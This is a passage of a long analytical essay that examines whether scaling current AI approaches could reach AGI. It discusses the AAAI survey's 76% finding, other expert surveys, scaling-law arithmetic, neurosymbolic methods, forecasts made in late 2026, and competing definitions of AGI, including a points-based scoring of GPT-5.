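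Despite these limits, the survey is decent evidence that many AAAI members in the winter of 2024–25 thought scaling up current approaches would probably not be enough to reach AGI. Most respondents thought so, and they were much more familiar with the subject than the general public. The survey is poor evidence of how strongly they held that opinion, and it can't support fine comparisons, such as whether doubt was more common among them than in another survey that found 70%.

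### The phrase "leading researchers"

The panel members fit the commentary's phrase "leading researchers" better than the survey's respondents do, and not everything they wrote was pessimistic. The chapter on embodied AI, chaired by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to intelligent robots that perform at human level, and suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

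David Danks, one of the commentary's authors, was also the second author of an earlier white paper that described the respondents more accurately. That paper, by Jensen and colleagues, appeared in July 2025, seven months before the commentary, and attributes the survey data to AAAI's members. Jensen and colleagues also held roundtable discussions for the paper with AAAI Fellows, whom the association honours as distinguished researchers, during and shortly after the conference at which Rossi presented the report. The phrase "leading researchers" would have fitted the Fellows well, but they discussed future directions for research and were not polled on scaling.

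The white paper also makes the supposed disconnect look smaller. It anticipates a successor to the current paradigm of large neural networks, just as earlier paradigms in AI gave way to new ones, and aims to correct the impression that "AI is done, except for the scaling". Danks then argued in Nature that general intelligence had already arrived. He could consistently hold both views, because a system might be as generally intelligent as an ordinary person and still fall short of much of what researchers hope to build.

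### What other surveys found

The most widely cited forecasts come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, including AAAI's own conference. Unlike AAAI, the survey's organisers asked for dates. They put two versions of a question about full automation to different random groups. One version asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. The other asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116.

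The two dates are 69 years apart. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better can also do every occupation better, and the second date should not be later than the first. Both versions asked what would be feasible, so delays in adopting the technology don't explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that wording significantly affects results across expert surveys and that experts have no track record in predicting AGI. AAAI published the result for only one wording of the scaling question, so the effect of a different wording on the 76% is unknown.

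Researchers' forecasts had also moved quickly. In the previous round, in summer 2022, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 round, little more than a year later, that date was 2047. The 2023 round added researchers from four more publication venues, but their answers were similar to those from the original venues, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. Because opinion can shift this quickly, AAAI's results from early 2025 may not reflect what researchers think at the end of 2026.

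*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey than AAAI's, found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI "is inevitable", while 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. This seems at first to contradict AAAI's survey. The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers responded between 20 June and 22 July 2024, probably before AAAI's respondents did.

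O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, documented their method much more fully than AAAI did. They identified 165,226 people who had written AI papers and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. Recipients began 7,595 questionnaires and completed 5,318, of which the researchers analysed 4,260. The stated response rate of 7.6% includes every questionnaire begun, while the completed ones amount to 5.3% of the invitations. With so few replies, self-selection is a serious problem here too, as the researchers acknowledge, but readers can see how large the problem is, which they can't do with AAAI's survey.

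The survey's organizers deliberately left AGI undefined. "Inevitable" also leaves the date and the method open, so a researcher could easily have agreed with both the 51% who thought AGI inevitable and the 76% who doubted scaling. If the groups who answered the two questions held the same mix of opinions, at least 27% must have done so, because 51% and 76% add up to 127%. Those researchers would have thought that AGI was coming, but not through scaling alone.

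Academics made up a large share of AAAI's sample, and corporate researchers might have more faith in scaling, since their employers were paying for it. In the London survey, however, 7% of respondents in firms named hype as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 4% of those in universities. This evidence is indirect because the question was not about scaling, but it weakens the assumption that more corporate respondents would have lowered the 76%.

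O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. They prefer AAAI's approach, which they describe as asking scientists to reflect on their own field. That description fits many of AAAI's questions, such as those about research priorities, but not the one about scaling. Calling an outcome "unlikely" is a forecast, and AAAI's is harder to check than the 2023 forecasts because it has no date.

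Other recent surveys covered other topics. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists about the technology's risks and benefits, and a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts about its effects on society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast is about how much AI will change society, and would be compatible with almost any view of scaling.

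None of these surveys included AAAI's scaling question, so they don't directly measure how many researchers changed their minds after the olympiad medals or the models of 2026. In May 2026 Ellison told Association Adviser that AAAI planned to add chapters to the report in the coming months, but she didn't mention a second survey.

Among AAAI's respondents who answered on the perception of AI, 59% supported a repository of predictions about AI's future abilities, which the community would regularly compare with what had happened. The chapter divides these supporters into 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed, which adds up to 69%, so at least one of the figures is wrong. AAAI's scaling forecast could not go into such a repository without a date, a definition of AGI and a rule for deciding which improvements count as scaling.

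## Why researchers doubted that scaling would be enough

Researchers who doubted scaling made two separate arguments. The first was that each gain from scaling costs more than the last, which leaves open that a rich enough company could still reach AGI this way. The second was that the design of LLMs rules out some abilities needed for AGI, however much a company spends on making them larger.

### What ten times more computing power buys

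Much of the confidence in scaling goes back to a 2020 OpenAI paper. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that an LLM's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase its size, data and computing power, and that some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of LLMs, accepts that this seemed true for a while. But in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) compares these "laws" to Moore's law, a trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed. The scaling laws describe how past models improved, which doesn't guarantee that future ones will improve in the same way.

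In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann published a widely used version of the law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

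The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D. With ten times as much computing power, developers can make both the model and its training data about 3.2 times larger. The table starts from DeepMind's model Chinchilla and applies the formula to three successive tenfold increases in computing power.

| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
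|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each step up in scale costs ten times as much as the one before and yields about 70% as much improvement. If the first model cost $10 million to train, the last would cost $10 billion at the same prices. The first step raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token from 14.4% to 15.5%. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues refitted the DeepMind data in 2024 and got different constants, but their version also shows steadily diminishing returns.

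The table assumes that developers can always find more text. In 2025 Live Science reported projections that human-written data would probably run out by the end of the decade. If the data stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens and developers used all the extra computing power to train a larger model, the first step would bring an improvement of 0.045 instead of 0.072. Even an infinitely large model would improve by only 0.083 in total. Developers can make up the shortage with artificial text, but models trained on other models' output may pick up their errors.

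Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist on the AAAI panel, told Live Science that the gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". Marcus's example was Grok 3, which still made occasional mistakes in basic maths and spelling even though Elon Musk's company used 15 times as much computing power for it as for Grok 2. These mistakes are weak evidence by themselves, since a much better model can still make some of the old mistakes, but they fit the pattern the formula predicts.

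The formula predicts loss, though, and people care about ability. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with difficult reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a model learns to give the correct token a probability of 90% instead of 10%. The model would reason far better, but its average loss would fall by only about 0.002, a thirtieth of the 0.072 drop from the first tenfold increase. Another model might achieve the same 0.072 drop by better predicting names, spelling and style, without reasoning any better.

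Marcus had made a similar point in 2022, when he wrote that the measures that improved with scale didn't capture "genuine comprehension". A defender of scaling can answer that good prediction eventually requires comprehension, because nobody can reliably predict the last line of a new proof without following it. That may be true, but the formula doesn't show how much scaling comprehension would require. The weak link between loss and ability also undermines the argument from diminishing returns, since a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability.

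### Abilities that may need a different design

Russell's deeper objection was that current approaches all train large "feedforward circuits". Such a circuit passes information through a fixed series of layers, so it does the same limited amount of work on every input. A program of a few lines can add numbers of any length, because it repeats one rule as often as needed. A fixed circuit can only approximate that rule, and must be very large to cover many cases. Russell called the result "a glorified lookup table", which needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps. He would look instead to methods such as probabilistic programming, in which a short program with random choices describes how part of the world works, and the computer infers which version of the program best explains the data.

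This objection is strongest against a model that answers immediately. When an LLM writes out its reasoning, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the same circuit runs thousands of times and can do more computation on harder problems. An LLM can also write the short addition program and run it. Russell's example of ordinary players beating supposedly superhuman Go programs is harder to answer. Those programs already search through many possible moves before playing, and the extra computation didn't remove the gap in what they had learned.

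Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks LLMs learn from the wrong kind of data. In Seoul in October 2026, he accepted that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). But most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict than language. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun wants to build world models, systems that learn physical and causal regularities and use them to predict the results of their own actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to do this at his start-up, AMI.

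At the end of November, LeCun repeated his claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He has supported this view for some years with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text in an LLM's training data.

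The calculation shows that text is a small part of what a child takes in, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children who are blind from birth still grow up intelligent. The claim also doesn't cover the many LLMs that now learn from more than text.

Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, told IBM in 2025 that some models could solve olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still fail at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do. She concluded that models need to "truly understand, not just predict". There is no agreed test for understanding, but unreliable arithmetic is a defect whatever its cause.

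The AGI chapter of her panel's report lists more specific weaknesses. According to The Decoder's summary, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, these include long-term planning, continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge or skill after training ends), memory of particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. If these abilities require a different design, loss could keep falling for years without models acquiring them.

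### The case for symbolic methods

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements and draws conclusions from them using fixed rules. The best-known attempt to do this for common sense is Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 and that now holds more than 25 million statements, according to Scientific American. Given that a daughter is a child, that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, Cyc can infer that seeing your daughter would make you smile. Anyone can inspect each step, and the conclusion is certain if the statements are true. But such statements often aren't true, since not everyone loves their children, and writing down all the exceptions is hopeless.

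Most advocates therefore want to combine symbolic methods with neural networks. While at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jiayuan Mao built a system in which a neural network recognises objects in a picture and a symbolic program works out how they are related, such as whether the rubber ball is behind the green cube. She reports that a neural network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her combined system needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. This is a large reduction, but the system worked in a narrow domain where the programmer knew beforehand which relations would matter.

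The chairs of the AAAI report's chapter on reasoning give a different reason for combining LLMs with symbolic programs. LLMs produce what the chairs call plausible reasoning, which is often right but not guaranteed to be. Symbolic programs can guarantee their results, and engineers already use them to verify computer chips and communication protocols. An AI system that acts by itself where mistakes are dangerous needs such guarantees much more than a chatbot does. Rossi proposed a similar combination to IBM, in which a language model generates an answer and a symbolic component checks that it makes logical sense.

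AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% put it at half or more, including 24.8% at three quarters or more. The other 38.2% put it at a quarter or less. The 61.8% is about 160 people, out of 475 who responded to the survey.

It's unclear what respondents were estimating a percentage of. Half of a system could mean half of its code, its computation or its reasoning steps. An LLM that spends a minute writing a program and a millisecond running it might be 50% symbolic by one measure and almost 0% by another. Other answers suggest that many respondents weren't using a strict definition of reasoning. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and only 37.4% thought that it must guarantee correct results. The clearest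 result is that 76.9% considered it very important to integrate learning with reasoning, which someone could believe without having any view about percentages.

A 2026 experiment gives the symbolic side some support. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. Case and Danger tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. AlexNot looks for the simplest program that reproduces the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. The combination of AlexNot and the neural system that had won the previous year's contest scored 31.53%, better than either did alone. This shows that the two methods solve partly different puzzles, but not that the largest LLMs need the same help, because the contest limits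 entrants to modest hardware. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

The doubters disagree about neurosymbolic approaches. Marcus is one of their best-known advocates, while LeCun has called them "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, opposes them on historical grounds. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten attempts to build human knowledge into machines. Rodney Brooks, later a member of the AAAI panel, replied that all these successes had also needed a lot of human ingenuity, according to AI100 (2021), a long-running Stanford study of the field. The two views are compatible, since people still have to invent the methods that improve with more computing power.

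### What developers added, and whether it was scaling

Since early 2025, developers have done much more than enlarge pretraining. The most important change was probably the greater use of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems that a program can mark. This training needs no human-written solutions, so it partly avoids the shortage of text that worried researchers who doubted scaling.

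The same training teaches models to reason for longer before they answer, which lets them try an approach, notice it has failed and start again. Developers also gave models tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and harnesses that let them work for hours. Later they had several copies of a model work on parts of one job and check one another's results.

This mostly counts as "scaling up current AI approaches" if the phrase covers putting more computing power into any method that researchers were already using, but not if it covers only larger pretraining runs. Reasoning models already existed when AAAI's panel was writing, and LLMs could already search the web and run code. Large teams of agents are the most doubtful case, because they depend on new ways of organising the work as well as on doing more of it.

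The doubters' statements support both a narrow reading of "scaling", as pretraining alone, and a broad one that includes longer reasoning. Russell told New Scientist that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense had plateaued", a remark repeated in TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough*. The phrase "in the conventional sense" suggests that he meant pretraining. Marcus discussed longer reasoning separately from "pure scaling" but also called it "a new thing to try to scale". The Decoder notes that the AAAI panel was already taking reasoning models into account when it listed fundamental shortcomings, so its doubts extended to the broad reading.

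On the narrow reading, the forecast may well be correct. The leading models of 2026 can neither confirm nor refute it, because none of them was produced by pretraining alone. The forecast now concerns an approach that no leading developer is pursuing.

The broad reading is harder to defend, mainly because of progress in mathematics. Patel (2026) traces how quickly models improved in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won olympiad gold. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. IBM's account of Rossi's views had named mathematics as an area where the weaknesses of LLMs were especially apparent, but by October 2026 LeCun was calling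 it one of their strengths.

Marcus's forecast has been more accurate than most. In February 2025 he pointed out that companies were demonstrating longer reasoning on maths and code, where they could generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that it would work well in the "open-ended real world". The breakthroughs in mathematics came in an area where he had allowed that the method might work. But he also expected only mild improvements from the whole industry, which was badly wrong for mathematics.

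Advocates of symbolic methods can also claim some of the credit. When an LLM writes a program and runs it, the program is a symbolic method, and Scientific American counts such systems as neurosymbolic. If a program that checks formal proofs grades the model's answers during reinforcement learning, symbolic AI has also helped to train the model. This is close to what Rossi proposed, but very different from Cyc, because no one had to write down the knowledge by hand and the LLM decides when to use the tool.

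### How much came from computing power

To separate the effects of computing power and better methods, researchers usually measure how much computing power a newer method needs to match an older result. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and colleagues did this for models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years of better methods have the same effect as eight times as much computing power. If developers also use ten times as much computing power, the new model performs as well as one built with the old methods and 80 times as much. Ho and colleagues attributed more of the improvement over the whole period to computing power than to methods.

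That result supports the believers in scaling for the years before the survey, but it can't show what drove progress afterwards. The study measured how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools contributed. These also make it harder to separate the effects of scale and new methods. Reinforcement learning, for example, is a new method that also makes far more computing power useful. It would have achieved little without the extra chips, which would have been less useful without it, so any percentage of the progress credited to each would be partly arbitrary.

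The evidence from 2026 is about the speed of progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Patel also reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

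These figures suggest that better methods are arriving faster, although the agents that help find them use a lot of computing power. They also suggest that scaling, even if it doesn't produce AGI directly, might produce systems good enough at research to invent whatever is missing. The survey question didn't cover this possibility. If that happened, the 76% would have been right that scaling wasn't enough, but that wouldn't have meant AGI was far away.

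### Where the forecasters stood in late 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many of the field's leading researchers, wrote in an essay of 13 November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. He had earlier given a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, on the Limitless Podcast, and at the start of 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

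The successes in mathematics changed his mind. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was learning to prove things but had shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. A persistent enough AI could try thousands of such changes. That seems right for small experiments, but finding out whether an idea helps the largest models may take an expensive training run, whereas a computer can check a formal proof with little computation. This could slow the process considerably.

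Patel doesn't think today's models are enough. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published eleven days after the essay, he still held that they lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their usefulness at work. He called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office jobs. He could agree with the 76% about scaling and still expect superintelligence by 2030.

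Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated research will speed up progress so much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published on 27 November, his median estimate for full automation was 2040, and he gave a chance of about 20% to an explosion of progress that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. This would require AI systems to keep improving themselves many times over with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data, and Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

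Even Erdil's forecast seems to have moved closer. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a title that would put AGI around 2055. His newer forecast appears to be 15 years earlier, but the two dates may not refer to quite the same thing, so the shift could be smaller. The guests compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. On that view, no amount of intelligence would automate an economy by itself.

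Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, held a view closer to Kokotajlo's. In an interview on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. He evidently thinks that better methods, as well as more chips, could bring the danger sooner.

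In December, Marcus told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because current systems still lack reliability and deep comprehension, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. Erdil also thinks full automation is probably many years off, but he expects AI in 2027 to beat any game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Robots that could do this in unfamiliar homes would weaken LeCun's case against current approaches, unless they used the kind of world model he advocates.

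## Which human sets the standard

Patel's forecast concerns AI that equals the best experts in every field, and Erdil's concerns machines that can do all human work. Chen and colleagues set a lower target. Their starting definition refers to the cognitive tasks that "a human" can do, which they note could mean an ordinary individual, the best expert at each task, or a composite person with the combined abilities of many people. They choose the individual because no actual person meets the other two standards. An outstanding chemist, for example, may be unable to speak Finnish or read a balance sheet. Humans are the clearest examples of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes all of them must be describing something other than general intelligence.

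### How few people are good at everything

A composite standard is demanding even when it requires only average ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing AI systems on the same tasks, and under the same conditions, as a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that scored below the sample's median in even one faculty would show "significant cognitive weaknesses", while one that beat the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

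Most people would score below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If the scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 beats the median in all ten, compared with one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty. With the same bell curves and a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 100,000 would match it.

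These figures support Chen and colleagues, since nobody denies that the other ten in 11 people have general intelligence. But they don't show that overall ability is the only fair standard. A definition could also require a minimum level in every faculty, set low enough for almost everyone to reach.

### Whether AGI has always meant more

A critic can accept all this and reply that "AGI" has always meant something beyond an ordinary person's ability. *Turing cycles* comes close to this position. It says that people adopted the term for something beyond ordinary AI after marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all sorts of machine learning, and that they often use it interchangeably with "superintelligence".

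The early definitions only partly support this reply. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, whose definition required systems that could work in almost any phase of an operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. No one person can do every job in a factory or an army, so this standard combines the abilities of many people. Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001, unaware of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book's definition required the ability to solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", which most people have. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) likewise defines AGI by the cognitive abilities "typical for humans".

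Goertzel's book also required some self-understanding, autonomous self-control and the ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems. Chen and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from intelligence, so their standard is lower than the book's for a reason unrelated to expertise.

The more demanding meaning seems to have spread later. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that the pioneers expected machines to overtake people eventually because, as Goertzel put it, "the human level is an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas himself distinguishes generality from ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. On this basis, he and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had already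 arrived.

Some researchers still distinguish clearly between AGI and superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They think that expert ability across a broad set of tasks would already be a form of superintelligence. Their own standard for superintelligence is higher. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The date matters because better tools make people more capable, and without a limit on technology the experts could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

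On the level of skill, the history mostly supports the commentary, but it can't show which meaning a survey respondent had in mind in early 2025, when both were in use.

### Definitions that researchers use

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine definitions of AGI and noticed the same ambiguity as the commentary, which cites them. They ask which people are meant when AGI is defined by the tasks that people can typically do. They compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would judge its English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. A system at their Competent level performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and the Expert and Virtuoso levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles. They thought Competent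 best matched many earlier ideas of AGI. In September 2023 they placed the leading LLMs one level below it, at "Emerging AGI".

Comparing a system only with skilled people sets a much higher standard. The median human speaks no Finnish, so a system that can produce a few phrases would beat them, but the median Finnish speaker is fluent. The choice of tasks also partly decides which human sets the standard. If the list of cognitive tasks includes foreign languages, law and programming, no single person reaches the Competent level, because nobody has most of those skills. If the list includes only things nearly everyone does, such as planning a day or following a story, an ordinary adult reaches that level.

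Three Google DeepMind papers, all co-authored by Legg, use different standards. Morris and colleagues compare AI with skilled adults, Burnell and colleagues with adults who finished secondary school, and Genewein and colleagues with the median human. Genewein and colleagues treat their standard as the same as Morris and colleagues' Competent level, though the two differ for every skill that most people lack.

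OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The natural comparison is with the people who now do each kind of work, so the standard is a composite of many trades and professions. Morris and colleagues thought this definition fitted their Virtuoso level better than Competent. They also discuss five tasks that Gary Marcus proposed in 2022. These include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without a bug and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form, and very few people could do all three.

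In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks, rather than as skill itself. If two students start with the same knowledge and get the same exam mark, one after ten lessons and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet's ARC puzzles therefore use new tasks and assume only basic knowledge that all test-takers share. According to AGI Society, ARC Prize, which runs the current versions, warns that even mastering its latest test would not prove AGI.

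Chen and colleagues answer the complaint about slow learning by saying that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a year. That is true, but the faster learner would probably also master the next game sooner. If general intelligence includes the ability to take on unfamiliar tasks, learning speed is part of it, and the commentary's answer works only for skills a system already has. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, made a similar complaint to Musser. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. That standard would exclude every human as well as today's LLMs, so it doesn't define human-level intelligence.

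In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) likewise treats intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. Most adults would fail this standard if it meant doing professional research, but would pass if it meant finding out how unfamiliar things work.

The AAAI report doesn't define AGI alongside its 76% figure, but the weaknesses listed in its AGI chapter suggest that the panel wouldn't let strength in mathematics make up for a serious gap elsewhere. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes that idea more exact by defining an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult.

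| Definition | Human standard | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One competent person | Show enough breadth and depth |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | The median adult with each skill | Match them on most cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | The median human | Match them on most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Show proficiency in ten domains |
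| OpenAI's charter | The people who do the work | Outperform them at most economically valuable work |
| Chollet | People with the same basic knowledge | Learn new tasks efficiently |
| Bennett | A scientist | Adapt and discover |

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked how much the choice matters. The paper applied six families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based purely on performance supported the claim. The levels of Morris and colleagues, the score of Hendrycks and colleagues and Chollet's learning efficiency did not. The economic definition could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and under the last position, AGI is not a yes-or-no matter. Aguilera Briones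 acknowledges choosing and scoring the definitions alone, so another judge might get different results.

Aguilera Briones also argues that better AI may not end the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things. That seems too pessimistic for most of the definitions. A system that beat the best human at every cognitive task would also beat the median human and the well-educated adult. Chollet's definition is the main exception, since a system could reach that level after learning very inefficiently.

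### How GPT-5 scored 57%

Like the commentary, Hendrycks and colleagues use an individual as the standard. They rule out a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know. Yet they concluded in October 2025 that the leading models were well short of AGI. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who helped with the AAAI chapter on AGI, and Gary Marcus.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their method on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by studying which test scores rise and fall together, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad domains from the theory and give each a maximum of ten points. They divide each domain into narrower abilities, describe tasks for each ability and award points for the abilities a model has. The sum is the AGI score, and 100% means AGI.

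| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

For reasoning, for instance, GPT-5 received full marks for deduction (two points), understanding what other people know (two) and planning (one). It received two of the four points for induction and did not receive the one point for working out unstated rules from feedback.

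Much of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues comes from the maximum of ten points per domain, which leaves no credit for ability above the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so an olympiad gold medal couldn't raise its score. Chen and colleagues count such achievements as evidence of depth.

GPT-5 lost 43 points, including ten on storing new memories, seven on speed, and 16 on seeing, hearing and holding anything other than text in working memory. A model can therefore lose many points without being bad at reasoning.

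Few people would score 100% either. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture and the value of a constant in an integral. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score means mastery of everything they test, which is more than a college degree requires. They started from one well-educated adult, but the standard they set is close to a composite of several.

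Disabilities show the same problem. A blind person would lose all ten points for visual processing but could obviously be generally intelligent. In the comments at Daily Nous, David Duffy compared LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and argued that such a deficit doesn't mean someone lacks general intelligence. GPT-5's 57% counts against it only if it is low compared with the scores of real people, including people with disabilities, and not just with 100%.

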